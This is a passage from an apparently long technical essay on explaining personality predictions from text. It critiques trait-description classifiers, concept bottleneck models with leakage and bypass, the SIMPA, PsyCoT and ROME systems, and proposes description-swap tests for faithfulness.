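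The words need checking too. The words with the highest weights for conscientiousness originally included "organized" and "meticulous". After the weighting, they included "on time", "sure-footed", "happy-go-lucky" and "likeable", though "likeable" sounds more like agreeableness. Wen and colleagues accept that the new words are less precise but value them because the model uses them more readily. Some of the sentences with gaps also have little to do with the writer. In "it's always ___", the adjective could describe the weather or a train.

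The F1 scores can't show that the adjectives helped, because F1 can rise when a system just answers "high" more often. Without any training examples, the revised list scored higher than the original adjectives on all four collections, for example 0.566 instead of 0.505 on Essays. With full training data, DesPrompt reached 0.678 on Essays and RoBERTa with bare labels reached 0.677. If F1 refers to the "high" label, as it usually does, a program that answered "high" to every essay would score about 0.68.

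### Descriptions that guide only the training

In TAE, the system of Hu and colleagues, ChatGPT writes the descriptions, which cover the typical content, sentiment and language style of each side of the four MBTI choices. BERT, a smaller network, converts the descriptions and a user's posts into lists of numbers and measures how similar the posts are to the descriptions.

TAE uses the similarities to soften the training labels. A member who declares the type "judging" would normally count as 100 per cent judging, although many people are near the middle of the scale. TAE gives the declared label a weight of 4, adds a share between 0 and 1 based on the similarities, and converts the totals for "judging" and "perceiving" into percentages with the formula 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between the two totals. The declared label alone would give 98.2 per cent. Because the similarity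 measure runs from −1 to 1, the descriptions can change the difference by at most 0.76. The training label for "judging" therefore stays between 96.2 and 99.2 per cent, whatever ChatGPT writes.

Unsurprisingly, the descriptions made almost no difference. On the Kaggle posts, the average F1 score was 72.07 out of 100 with them and 72.02 without them. Most of TAE's advantage came from ChatGPT's analyses of the posts. TAE uses both the analyses and the descriptions only in training, and it makes predictions from the posts alone. Someone shown a prediction with ChatGPT's description of "judging" might take the description for a reason, but TAE doesn't use it to make the prediction.

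A 2025 successor, *Leveraging the Dual Capabilities of LLM* by Bi, Kou and colleagues, uses descriptions more heavily. GPT-4 writes a description of each of the 16 MBTI types, starting from official accounts. Training then moves the numerical summary of a user's posts closer to the description of that user's type and away from the other 15. Without this component, the average F1 score on the Kaggle posts fell from 77.79 to 72.37. The comparison removes the descriptions and the extra training step together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the meaning of the descriptions and how much from sorting users into 16 groups. Training with 16 unrelated texts in place of the descriptions would help separate the two effects. As in TAE, the model doesn't use the descriptions after training.

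### Descriptions in prompts

With today's LLMs, a developer can put the description in the prompt. Di Cursi and colleagues compared two prompts on four small open models. The short prompt named the trait, and the longer one added an overview of the trait, statements about its facets, and lists of adjectives. The longer prompt nearly eliminated unusable answers. With the short prompt, Phi-3 failed to give a valid answer for more than 80 per cent of the essays, but with the longer prompt it always gave one. Gains in accuracy were small and inconsistent.

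The longer prompt also made the models answer "high" more often, whether or not the person was high on the trait. This may have happened because the prompt listed facet statements only for the "high" answer. The models had no further training between the two conditions, so the prompt must have caused the change. Prompt wording can therefore change a prediction without making it depend more on the person.

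An earlier study, *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?* (2023), found a similar tilt when ChatGPT rated letters by Czech participants, with and without a psychological description of the trait in the prompt. Di Cursi and colleagues report that prompts with a description did best, but that the model still often answered "high", rarely answered "low", and did worse than human raters.

The accuracy figures for Affective-NLI, TAE and DesPrompt are now mainly of historical interest because all three rely on language models from 2023 or earlier. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, compared 38 models without task-specific training on 22 datasets covering topics, sentiment, intentions and emotions. Models trained on NLI stopped improving as they grew larger. A reranker, a model that search engines use to score how well a document matches a query, did best, with an average F1 of 0.72. General LLMs with 4 to 12 billion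 parameters reached 0.67. None of the datasets covers personality, so the ranking may differ there. Affective-NLI rebuilt around a reranker would still produce one score for each pair of text and description.

### What a user can inspect and change

| Design | What is visible for one prediction | Where the description enters |
|---|---|---|
| Bare-label classifier | The probability | Nowhere |
| Affective-NLI | Emotion tags, both descriptions, and the "yes" and "no" probabilities for each | Input to the prediction |
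| DesPrompt | The probability and weight of every adjective | As adjectives that the model can choose |
| TAE and its 2025 successor | A probability for each MBTI choice | Training only |
| LLM with a description in the prompt | The prompt and the answer | Input to the prediction |

None of these designs identifies which passage affected the prediction. In Affective-NLI, the 0.76 is a single score for all five of the nurse's sentences against the whole positive description. The drug chart may have matched "detail-oriented", the lists may have matched "organized", and the forgotten birthday may have counted against "responsible". The score could also have come from the word "ward". A user can check the emotion tags one by one, but even these may not be reasons for the result, because the model also receives the original words.

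Wen and colleagues use a case study to support their claim that the results are interpretable. A member of the team played "Mrs. Thompson", an elderly woman talking to a chatbot. When she complains about her arthritis, her runaway cat and the weather, the system tags this as anger and puts neuroticism at 54 per cent. When she adds that the world seems to be against her, the system tags this as sadness and raises the figure to 68 per cent. The rise is easy to understand, and the description of neuroticism mentions worry and mood swings, but the emotion tag alone could have caused it. The team did not test this by removing any phrase or tag. Because Mrs. Thompson is fictional, there is also no true score to compare with the 68 per cent.

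The better argument for these designs is that people can read the descriptions and object to them. Affective-NLI includes emotional expressiveness in its description of high openness and being "emotionally guarded" in its description of low openness. A psychologist could point out that a curious but reserved person fits part of each description. With a bare label, this disagreement about what openness means would be hidden in the training data, and a developer would need new labels to change the definition.

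Descriptions are also easy to edit. A developer could replace the broad description of conscientiousness with two narrower ones, "keeps things in order" and "remembers obligations to other people". The nurse might score high on the first and low on the second. Such changes are easiest with a zero-shot model. A model fine-tuned on ten fixed descriptions wasn't trained on the new ones, so the developer would have to test whether its answers still make sense.

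Some recent systems, such as ROME in *Ask, Answer, and Detect*, use narrower statements taken from questionnaires. *BIG5-TPoT* (Le, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) uses questionnaire items to weight the sentences of a text, so a user can at least see which sentences got more weight in the input.

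## Using questionnaire items as intermediate steps

A questionnaire divides a trait into narrow statements, and a system can use those statements as steps between the text and the prediction. It first estimates how the nurse would answer items such as "does a thorough job", and then computes her conscientiousness from the estimates. The item scores are also the explanation. If the calculation uses only these scores, the explanation can't be wrong about which scores produced the prediction of 0.82.

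### The concept bottleneck

Computer scientists call this design a concept bottleneck. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied networks that first predict a set of concepts chosen by people and then compute the answer from those concepts alone:

y = f(g(x)).

The function g turns the input x into a list of concept scores, and f turns those scores into the prediction y. One such model graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs. Another identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

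Suppose g scores the nurse from 1 to 5 on three items, giving her a 5 for "does a thorough job", a 4 for "keeps things in order" and a 2 for "remembers obligations". The function f adds up the scores, subtracts 9 (the total for someone who is neutral on all three), multiplies by 0.75 and converts the result, z, into a probability with 1/(1 + e^−z). Her total is 11, so z is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. If a colleague who knows her work changes the 5 to a 3, z drops to 0 and the probability to 0.50.

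Koh and colleagues call such a change an intervention. When they corrected mistaken concept scores, the final predictions became much more accurate. The bottleneck itself caused little loss of accuracy. On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models had a slightly smaller error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). On the birds, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9 per cent of the time, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network.

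The text can affect the prediction only through the scores, so the formula guarantees a faithful account of how f turns scores into a prediction, but not of how g turns text into scores. The function g is an ordinary neural network, and it might give the nurse a 5 for "does a thorough job" because of the word "ward". The high score would still have raised the probability, but the formula wouldn't show whether the drug chart had raised the score.

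Developers can train the two functions in three ways. In independent training, g learns to predict the true concept values and f learns from those true values. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. In joint training, both learn at once, and training adjusts g's scores partly to make f's predictions more accurate. Joint training gave the best result on the birds, but it can also lead g's scores to carry information beyond the concepts they are supposed to measure.

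### Leakage

That extra content is called leakage. Suppose a system uses only the item "does a thorough job", and everyone in the sample would answer 4. After joint training, g outputs 4.1 for people who mention a hospital and 3.9 for everyone else. Rounded for display, every score is an accurate 4. But the function f computes 1/(1 + e^(−15.2(s − 4))) from the unrounded score s, which gives 0.82 for people who mention a hospital and 0.18 for the others. The nurse's explanation would be "thoroughness: 4", the same as everyone's, even though her prediction depends on decimals that encode her workplace. If an auditor rounds the scores before they reach f, everyone gets 0.50.

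In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) produced the effect using points in four clusters at different heights on a plane. The only concept was whether a point lay in the upper or lower half. The labels alternated from cluster to cluster, so knowing the half didn't help predict the label. With yes-or-no concept scores, accuracy was 0.495, about chance. With scores between 0 and 1, it rose to 0.856, because the score also reflected how far a point was from the dividing line.

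Rounding closes this channel, but it also discards information about uncertainty. A middling score for "remembers obligations" may mean only that the text offers little evidence. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' data sets, where uncertainty about the concept helped predict the label, rounded scores gave an accuracy of only 0.519. They then ran the concept network many times with random parts switched off and averaged the rounded answers. Accuracy on that data set rose to 0.952, while on the four clusters it stayed at chance.

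A formal definition uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms:

- Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where C is the true concept value, Ĉ the model's version of it and Y the label. The model's score then says more about the label than the true value does.
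- Inter-concept leakage occurs when the score for one concept says more about another concept than the true values do.

In the example, everyone's true answer is 4, so the true answer carries no information about the label. Suppose half the sample mention a hospital, and 82 per cent of this half have the label "high", compared with 18 per cent of the others. The model's score then carries 0.32 bits of information about the label, all of it leakage.

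Checking that the concept scores are accurate will not expose leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helped it predict "male". Leakage can be measured directly, but this takes care. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in synthetic data that the stability of their measure depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

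*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests that a developer could adapt to questionnaires. The first test shuffles the item answers among the people in the training data and retrains the system. The shuffled answers are unrelated to the texts or the traits, so a system that still predicts the traits well must be getting the information from somewhere else. The second test replaces the system's item scores with the true answers. Accuracy should rise or stay the same, and a drop suggests that the system relied on something that the true answers don't contain. In these tests, a bottleneck that had learned its concepts without human labels showed strong leakage, meaning that it passed on information beyond the concepts themselves.

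### Bypass

Information can also bypass the concepts, because many designs give the last step a direct encoding of the text, ψ(x), as a second input. The formula then becomes y = f(g(x), ψ(x)). Suppose that z is still 1.5 for the nurse, but her item scores contribute 0.3 and the direct encoding contributes 1.2. Removing the items would lower the probability from 0.82 to 0.77, while removing the direct encoding would lower it to 0.57. Even if the item scores are accurate and free of leakage, a list of them would leave out most of what produced the prediction.

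A test for leakage can miss a bypass. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores for four designs, and the one with the lowest scores, 0.0017 and 0.0000, predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept scores contained nothing extra because the prediction did not need them. Interventions are more informative. If changing a concept score has no effect on the prediction, the prediction does not use that score. If it has some effect, the bypass still prevents a clean test of a single concept, as Koh and colleagues point out, because the input also affects the answer through the bypass.

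A bypass can be useful during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier text classifier, CT-CBM, whose bypass carries information the concepts can't express. This reduces the pressure to encode that information in the concept scores. The developers then remove the bypass, so the finished classifier works from the concepts alone.

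Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate all leakage is a mistake because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognize reptiles, and forbidding every other source of information makes it transparent but too inaccurate to use. He shows that a leaky model can still respond properly to interventions if its training includes cases where someone has supplied all the concepts. He also notes that even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions if its list is incomplete. This is a good argument for tolerating some leakage in a tool whose users correct it as they go, but it doesn't justify a rationale that presents the named concepts as the whole reason for a prediction.

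The argument is also weaker for questionnaires than for animals. When a Big Five label comes from a questionnaire, the answers to its items fully determine the label, so the list of concepts is complete by definition. The function f can be the published scoring key, which needs no training, and g can learn from real answers without being rewarded for predicting the trait. Such a system would have no bypass, and its training would do little to encourage leakage, although g might still treat "ward" as a sign of thoroughness. However, developers usually have only the final label, because asking every user to fill in a questionnaire is expensive and intrusive.

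### Concepts labelled by another model

Developers who lack concept labels often get them from another model. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class of text and scored every training text by its similarity to each concept. They then "corrected" the scores by setting a text's score for a concept to zero if ChatGPT had proposed that concept for a class other than the text's true one. A favourable film review that complained about the soundtrack would therefore score zero on every concept proposed for unfavourable reviews. The correction raised accuracy on restaurant and business reviews from 93.1 to 98.1 per cent, about the same as an ordinary network's, but it also meant that the concept scores partly restated the label. The team evaluated faithfulness by asking people whether the concepts matched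 the texts and which explanations were better, but such ratings measure plausibility instead.

High accuracy is not evidence that the concepts match their names. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) examined bottlenecks added to a network after training. They replaced the concepts with an equal number of random combinations of the network's internal values. The random combinations did almost as well as the meaningful concepts, because enough of them preserve most of the original information and f can learn to recover it. In a personality system with 60 items, the 60 scores could likewise carry information unrelated to what the items mean. A useful comparison would be the same system with 60 items about something irrelevant, such as food.

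Their second experiment used computer-drawn objects with known shapes, colours and textures. Every bottleneck classified the objects almost perfectly with its trained f. The researchers then replaced each trained f with the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes.

| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy with the trained f | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels on the same kind of image | 1.00 | 1.00 |
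| True labels, a quarter of them randomly wrong | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True labels on very different images | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| An object-detection model | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Chance is about 0.03. In the last row, the concept scores were nearly useless as measurements of shape and colour, but the trained f compensated for this. Random mistakes in the labels did little harm because they cancelled out in training, but systematic mistakes, such as reporting a boat wherever there is water, did not cancel out. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a bottleneck faithful when its scores match the true concepts, which is closer to what psychologists mean by valid. A personality study could easily copy their exchange of f by replacing the trained f with the questionnaire's scoring key and measuring how much accuracy remains.

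### Three personality systems

SIMPA, by Gjurković, matches sentences to questionnaire items and adds up the matches. In PsyCoT (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a language model rates the items before it chooses a label. *Ask, Answer, and Detect* introduces ROME, a network trained to predict item answers.

| System | Source of the item scores | Last step | Can the text bypass the items? |
|---|---|---|---|
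| SIMPA (without training on labels) | Similarity between a sentence and an item | Adding up the matches | No |
| PsyCoT | Ratings by GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 chooses "high" or "low" | Yes, the text is still in the prompt |
| ROME | A network trained on answers by GPT-4o | A trained classifier | Yes, through a direct encoding of the posts |

### SIMPA: matching sentences to items

SIMPA follows the Realistic Accuracy Model, a psychological theory of how people judge each other. Under this theory, an accurate judgement needs a relevant cue that is available to the judge, and the judge has to notice it and use it properly. SIMPA takes its relevant cues from validated questionnaires. It searches a person's writing for statements that mean nearly the same as a questionnaire item and show the same trait. For example, "I just hate crowded places" is a good match for "I avoid crowds", while "I work in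 a crowded place" has similar wording but doesn't indicate the trait.

In the main implementation, the program splits a user's comments into sentences and keeps those that contain the word "I", about 36 per cent of all sentences in PANDORA. A language model trained to recognize paraphrases then scores how similar each of these sentences is to each questionnaire item, and scores above a threshold count as matches. Depending on the item, a match counts for or against a trait. The program combines the matches into scores for items, then for facets, then for the five traits.

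Suppose the threshold is 0.60. For the nurse, the drug chart sentence matches "I pay attention to details" at 0.72 and the lists match "I like order" at 0.63. The forgotten birthday matches an item about neglecting duties at 0.66, which counts against conscientiousness. The simplest scoring rule gives 0.72 + 0.63 − 0.66 = 0.69. An auditor knows without any experiment that removing the drug chart would lower this total by 0.72. Her job can affect the total only if the sentence about it matches an item. The calculation doesn't explain why the similarity model returned 0.72, and such models make mistakes. Gjurković mentions "I feel welcomed", which could match "I make people feel welcome" although the two describe different people's behaviour.

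SIMPA can also leave a trait unscored when it finds too few matches, whereas most classifiers would return a probability even for a text about the weather. If the developer requires five matches per trait, the nurse gets no conscientiousness score. Someone else might get a score for openness but not neuroticism, or for one facet of neuroticism but not another. To find more matches, SIMPA can add strong statements by real users to its list of items and search again. This helps it handle informal language, but psychologists have not validated the new statements as they did the original items.

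Gjurković evaluated SIMPA on the PANDORA users with Big Five scores. As input to trained predictors, the matches were competitive with the usual text features. Without training on personality labels, they predicted better than earlier features and contained information about personality that those features lacked. In another experiment, the program selected small sets of matched statements, and people and LLMs judged traits from them. Gjurković concludes that such selection can speed up an expert's work, and he describes SIMPA's assessments as comparable to human evaluations.

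These results support SIMPA's accuracy, but its faithfulness depends on how a developer uses it. If the score is a fixed sum of the matches, the list of matches shows how the score was calculated. If a trained predictor takes the matches as input instead, it can give any item any weight, including a negative weight for "I like order", so the developer has to report those weights as part of the explanation.

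### PsyCoT: rating the items before choosing

PsyCoT uses the same kind of items in a conversation with GPT-3.5. The prompt contains the person's text and the rules for scoring the questionnaire. GPT-3.5 then rates one statement per turn from 1 to 5, such as a statement that the person does a thorough job. After the last statement, it is instructed to choose between "high" and "low" on the trait "according to above scores".

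On the student essays, rating questionnaire items first raised the average F1 score from 54.20 to 58.43 out of 100, compared with asking for the trait directly. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, from 58.70 to 59.64. On 200 members of the MBTI forum, F1 rose from 54.59 to 65.22. F1 on the essays also varied with the questionnaire, from 58.43 with 44 items to 57.42 with 20 and 54.73 with 10. Rating the items lowered F1 for neuroticism from 59.95 to 56.58. Yang and colleagues suggest that the many negative emotions in the essays led to high ratings on items about worry and moodiness.

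GPT-3.5 rates the items before it chooses "high" or "low" for a trait, but it does not calculate the choice from the ratings. The person's text is still in the prompt when GPT-3.5 makes the choice, so the text can influence it directly. PsyCoT computes the average rating for each trait only as a double check. If the nurse's ratings for conscientiousness averaged 2.8, the scoring key would give "low", but GPT-3.5 could still answer "high". The correlation between the average rating and the choice was above 0.70 for agreeableness, extraversion and openness, and lower for conscientiousness and neuroticism. Even a high correlation would not show that the ratings caused the choice, since both depend on the same text.

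A developer could easily remove the bypass by deleting the text from the prompt before the last question, or by skipping that question and reporting the average rating. Either change would make the ratings the real basis of the label. An auditor who can't change the design could edit the ratings in the conversation, for example from 5 to 1, and check whether the label changes.

### ROME: learning item answers from a role-player

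ROME goes through three stages:

1. *Ask.* GPT-4o plays the part of each user in the training data and answers a 60-item MBTI-style questionnaire on a scale from −3 to 3. The prompt includes the user's posts and the user's true MBTI type. The researchers average several answers to each item.
2. *Answer.* A smaller network learns to predict these answers from the posts. It has 32 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that mixes their outputs differently for each user and item.
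3. *Detect.* ROME weights the predicted answers, mixes them with a direct encoding of the posts, and predicts each of the four MBTI choices.

GPT-4o generated answers only for the users in the training data, so ROME's accuracy doesn't come from being given the true types of the people it is tested on. The problem is with the meaning of the item scores, because the generated answers contain part of the label, as the corrected concept scores in text bottlenecks do. Suppose the nurse is a training user who has declared the type "judging" and has written nothing about deadlines. GPT-4o can still answer an item about deadlines as a typical "judging" person would, and the smaller network then learns to connect her words, including "ward", with that answer.

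*Ask, Answer, and Detect* reports that two sets of role-played answers for the same user differed by an average of 0.28 points per item, on a scale from −3 to 3. Answers for two users of the same type differed by 0.53, and answers for users of different types by 1.91. The posts clearly had some influence. For example, one ISTP user had written about having no desire to write anything and another about making films, and GPT-4o's answers for them about creative expression were opposite every time. But 0.53 is a small difference between two people, considering how much people of the same type can differ. The forum members never filled in this questionnaire, so the role-played answers can't be compared with real ones.

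The researchers also trained ROME on answers that GPT-4o gave without being told the type, and the average score fell from 91.73 to 85.41. When GPT-4o was given the type but no posts, the score fell to 68.42. GPT-4o therefore needed the posts to produce useful training answers, and being given the true type added about six points.

The item weights have a similar weakness. Each weight is the product of a reliability score and an importance score. Reliability is high when GPT-4o gives much the same answer each time. Importance is the difference between the average answers of the two groups, such as introverts and extraverts. Because GPT-4o had been told who was an introvert, an item can get a high weight simply because GPT-4o associates it with introverts. A high weight therefore shows that the item separates the role-played groups, but not necessarily real ones.

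The last stage contains the bypass. For each MBTI choice, a gate combines two lists of numbers:

z = γ · v + (1 − γ) · s.

Here v is the direct encoding of the posts and s is the list of weighted item answers for that choice. A small network sets the gate, γ, to a value between 0 and 1 for each user. When γ is 0.7, the mix is 70 per cent v and 30 per cent s. Even if the nurse's item answers were all neutral, v could still give the classifier information about her job.

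### Removing parts of ROME

The complete ROME system reached an average macro-F1 of 91.73 on the MBTI forum posts, compared with 87.12 for the best earlier method. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. ROME reached 82.70 on Reddit comments from PANDORA, but only 64.14 on the student essays, where it used a Big Five questionnaire. The forum posts may be unusually easy to classify because members discuss personality types and, as Yang and colleagues noticed, often use abbreviations for them.

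To find out how much the items contribute, the researchers removed parts of the system. There are two ways to do this. Removing a part and retraining the rest shows how well a system can do without it. Removing the part from the trained system and changing nothing else shows how much that system depends on it. Suppose the posts and the item answers both reveal a person's job. A system retrained without the items might lose almost no accuracy, because it can get the job from the posts. The original system might do far worse without its items, because it never had to use the posts for that purpose. Only the second method bears directly on an explanation of the original system's predictions, although suddenly removing an input can also disrupt a network in ways that have little to do with the missing information.

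The table gives macro-F1 on the forum posts. The first row is calculated from the number of users with each label in the test data.

| Version | Introversion/ extraversion | Sensing/ intuition | Thinking/ feeling | Perceiving/ judging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 43.1 | 46.2 | 35.2 | 38.2 | 40.7 |
| Complete ROME | 92.24 | 95.90 | 97.45 | 81.32 | 91.73 |
| Without the direct encoding of posts | 86.56 | 71.21 | 94.18 | 48.51 | 75.12 |
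| Without item evidence | 42.33 | 92.35 | 75.11 | 53.27 | 65.77 |
| Highest-weighted item removed | 92.06 | 88.16 | 96.33 | 81.02 | 89.39 |
| Random item removed | 92.01 | 95.08 | 97.21 | 81.09 | 91.35 |
| Lowest-weighted item removed | 92.16 | 95.81 | 97.45 | 81.43 | 91.71 |

The averages suggest that both routes matter and the items matter more, but the contrast between the columns is much larger. Without item evidence, the score for introversion and extraversion falls to 42.33, no better than calling everyone an introvert, while the score for sensing and intuition stays at 92.35. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the first prediction depends entirely on the items and the second hardly needs them, so a list of item answers would explain only the first well.

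The 92.35 is doubtful, however. About 86 per cent of the test users are intuitive types, so a program that labelled everyone intuitive would have a macro-F1 of 46.2, but its F1 on the label "intuition" alone would be 92.5, almost exactly the reported figure. Two plain classifiers built on the language model BERT scored 53.88 and 57.82 on this choice, and a more elaborate one, Transformer-MD, reached 69.10. Removing a single item also lowered the score to 88.16, a bigger loss than removing all the items. One possible explanation is that this column reports F1 for "intuition" and that the version without items gives nearly everyone that label. An auditor should ask for the number of right and wrong answers for each label before concluding that the posts are enough to predict this choice.

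*Ask, Answer, and Detect* says that the researchers removed single items from the trained system, but not whether they retrained the versions without posts and without item evidence. The scores don't settle the question. An ordinary BERT classifier using the posts scored 64.05 on introversion and extraversion, so a retrained ROME without items should do better than 42.33. But versions that the researchers must have retrained did almost as badly, including one that scored 47.02 with training answers that came from the type alone. The scores of 75.12 and 65.77 therefore can't be used to divide a particular prediction between posts and items.

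Other changes show how much the result depends on the way ROME predicts the item answers.

| Change | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| No item weights | 88.47 |
| Plain average in place of the gate | 88.50 |
| Router that uses only the user's posts | 89.30 |
| Equal mix of all experts | 85.05 |
| One network with the text of each item, no experts | 78.14 |
| One network without the text of the items | 68.82 |
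| No separate training on item answers beforehand | 69.21 |
| 12 randomly chosen items in place of 60 | 84.16 |

Performance dropped to 68.82 even though that version learned from the same role-played answers as the complete system, so having the answers as training material was not enough. Twelve random items preserved most of the performance, either because the items overlap heavily, as items in a good questionnaire do, or because each contains much of the information in the label. Training with irrelevant items, or with real answers from a few hundred people, would help distinguish these explanations.

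The single-item removals are ROME's best evidence of faithfulness. The researchers kept the trained system fixed and changed only the item evidence, so the results describe the system that made the predictions. Removing the highest-weighted item for each choice lowered the average to 89.39, while removing the lowest-weighted one left it at 91.71, an order that agrees with the weights. But more than four-fifths of the loss came from sensing and intuition, the column with the doubtful score. For the other three choices, removing the top item lowered the score by about one point or less, so their item evidence is spread over many items or partly replaceable by the posts.

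Individual predictions can depend much more on one item. For one ISTJ user, removing "You enjoy solitary hobbies or activities more than group ones" moved the introversion score by 3.19 on the z scale, enough to lower a probability from 0.95 to 0.44. Removing an item about avoiding phone calls moved the score by 0.62. It would be faithful to say that the first item mattered more to this prediction than the second.

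The step from posts to predicted item answers remains untested. After the prediction, GPT-4o picked a post about reading a good book in a warm bed to illustrate the item about solitary hobbies, but nobody deleted the post to check whether the predicted answer would change.

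## Testing whether the trait description is used

The strong reading of the nurse's rationale is that the words "organized, responsible, diligent" helped produce the 0.82. An auditor can check this with a description-swap test, changing the description while keeping her five sentences fixed and measuring how much the probability changes.

Suppose the nurse's classifier is an LLM whose prompt contains the name "conscientiousness", a description of people high on the trait, her text, and a question about whether she is high on it. The name and the description normally support the same answer, so the test has to separate them to show which of them affected the original result.

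### Five changes to the prompt

| Variant | What the classifier receives | Result if it uses the description | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same name, and the same description in other words | No change | It responds to wording |
| No description | The name alone | Any result is possible | Nothing by itself |
| Another trait's description | "Conscientiousness", described as "sociable, talkative, outgoing" | The rating now reflects sociability | The name outweighs the description |
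| Neutral name | "Trait K", with the right description | No change | It depends on the name |
| Reversed description | "Conscientiousness", described as "disorganized, careless, impulsive" | A steep drop for a careful writer | The name outweighs the description, or it only matches words |

Two of these changes, the paraphrase and the neutral name, should not affect the output, and neither should reordering the descriptions if the prompt contains several. The paraphrases also give the noise floor, which is how much the output varies when only the wording changes. For example, the model might return probabilities between 0.80 and 0.84 for the nurse across five paraphrases.

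The neutral name has to replace the real one everywhere, including in the answer options and the description itself, which may contain words such as "conscientious". The test also needs texts for which the two descriptions call for different answers. The nurse's text is suitable because it shows care but little sociability. For someone who is both organized and outgoing, the probability could stay high after the swap even if the classifier followed the description exactly. Because one text is not enough, the auditor should run all the variants on the same few hundred texts and report the average change and its spread.

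If developers have fine-tuned the classifier, the auditor should swap the descriptions without retraining it, because retraining would teach it the new pairing. (The comparison of trait names with descriptions in Affective-NLI was not a test of this kind.)

A reversed description can also reveal word matching. *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification* (2021) found that BERT without inference training could compete with versions that had it, and raised the concern that such classifiers rely heavily on superficial word patterns. To test for this, an auditor can reverse the description once with opposites, such as "disorganized, careless", and once by negating the original words, as in "not organized, never responsible, rarely diligent". If only the opposites lower the nurse's probability, the classifier is probably matching words or handling negation badly.

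### The nurse's results

The nurse's probability is 0.81 without the description and 0.80 with a description of sociability under the name "conscientiousness", but it falls to 0.55 with the right description under the name "Trait K". To complete the table, the auditor should also run "Trait K" with the sociability description and with no description.

| Name in the prompt | Right description | Sociability description | No description |
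|---|---|---|---|
| "Conscientiousness" | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| "Trait K" | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The differences in the first row are within the noise floor, so the classifier gives the trait the same rating under its usual name whatever the description is. The second row gives the baseline for the 0.55. With no real name and no description, the classifier returns 0.52, so the right description adds only 0.03, whereas the name "conscientiousness" adds 0.29 without any description.

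The strong reading of the rationale is therefore false for this prediction. More accurately, the text fits whatever the classifier associates with the word "conscientiousness". This matters to a developer who wants to change the definition, because editing the description to exclude behaviour at work will probably leave the nurse's score at about 0.82.

### When the model already knows the trait

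A psychologist would also rate the nurse the same with or without a printed definition of conscientiousness, because psychologists know what the word means. An LLM has learned from much text about personality, and its own idea of the trait may match the description. If so, removing the description won't change the rating, even though the model is applying the concept that the description expresses. The variant without a description therefore proves nothing by itself.

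The objection also weakens the variant that uses another trait's description. A psychologist who saw "conscientiousness" defined as "sociable, talkative, outgoing" might assume a printing error and ignore the definition. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) observed something similar in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, where GPT-4 declined to answer when given plainly wrong definitions of entailment and contradiction. Ignoring a bad definition can be good judgement, so an auditor shouldn't count it as a simple failure.

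The neutral name avoids both problems. "Trait K" has no familiar meaning that the model could use instead of the description, and no error for it to correct. The model may recognize conscientiousness from the description and then use what it learned in training, but it needs the description to do so. A classifier that uses descriptions should give the nurse about 0.82 for "Trait K" with the right description, and much less with the sociability description or the reversed one. The objection can explain her 0.81 and perhaps her 0.80, but not the 0.55.

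Another answer is to add a rule the model can't have learned before. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, did this with codebooks, in which political scientists define the categories for sorting texts. They added a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the text discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the text. The label should change only when both additions are present. The two models they tested, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, did poorly.

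For the nurse, the rule could be that the trait does not apply to anyone who mentions a garden. The auditor would run the classifier on her text with and without the garden, and test each version with and without the rule in the description. If the probability drops only when the garden and the rule are both present, the classifier has used the description. A drop whenever the rule is present would suggest that adding any restriction lowers the probability.

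An auditor can also ask the model to define the trait. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar each answer was to the official definition in each of six data sets. Within a data set, models whose answers were closer to the definition tended to label more accurately (a partial correlation of 0.41 over 54 pairs of model and data set). If a model's account of conscientiousness closely matches the supplied description, it is unsurprising if removing the description leaves the output unchanged. But the account is itself a self-explanation, and the model may use a different definition when it rates a text.

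None of this refutes the weak reading, that the classifier responds to the kind of behaviour the description names. The word "conscientiousness" may still activate an accurate concept of the trait. To test the weak reading, the auditor has to change the nurse's text instead of the description.

### How well language models follow definitions

An instruction can improve a model's answers even if the model doesn't use its meaning. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts described the task ("Can we infer that...?"), while others included irrelevant text, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes. After a few training examples, models did as well with the irrelevant prompts as with the good ones, even GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Models did far worse when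 the prompt had no added text. An auditor who deletes a trait description should therefore also try replacing it with irrelevant text of the same length, because deletion changes the prompt's form as well as its content.

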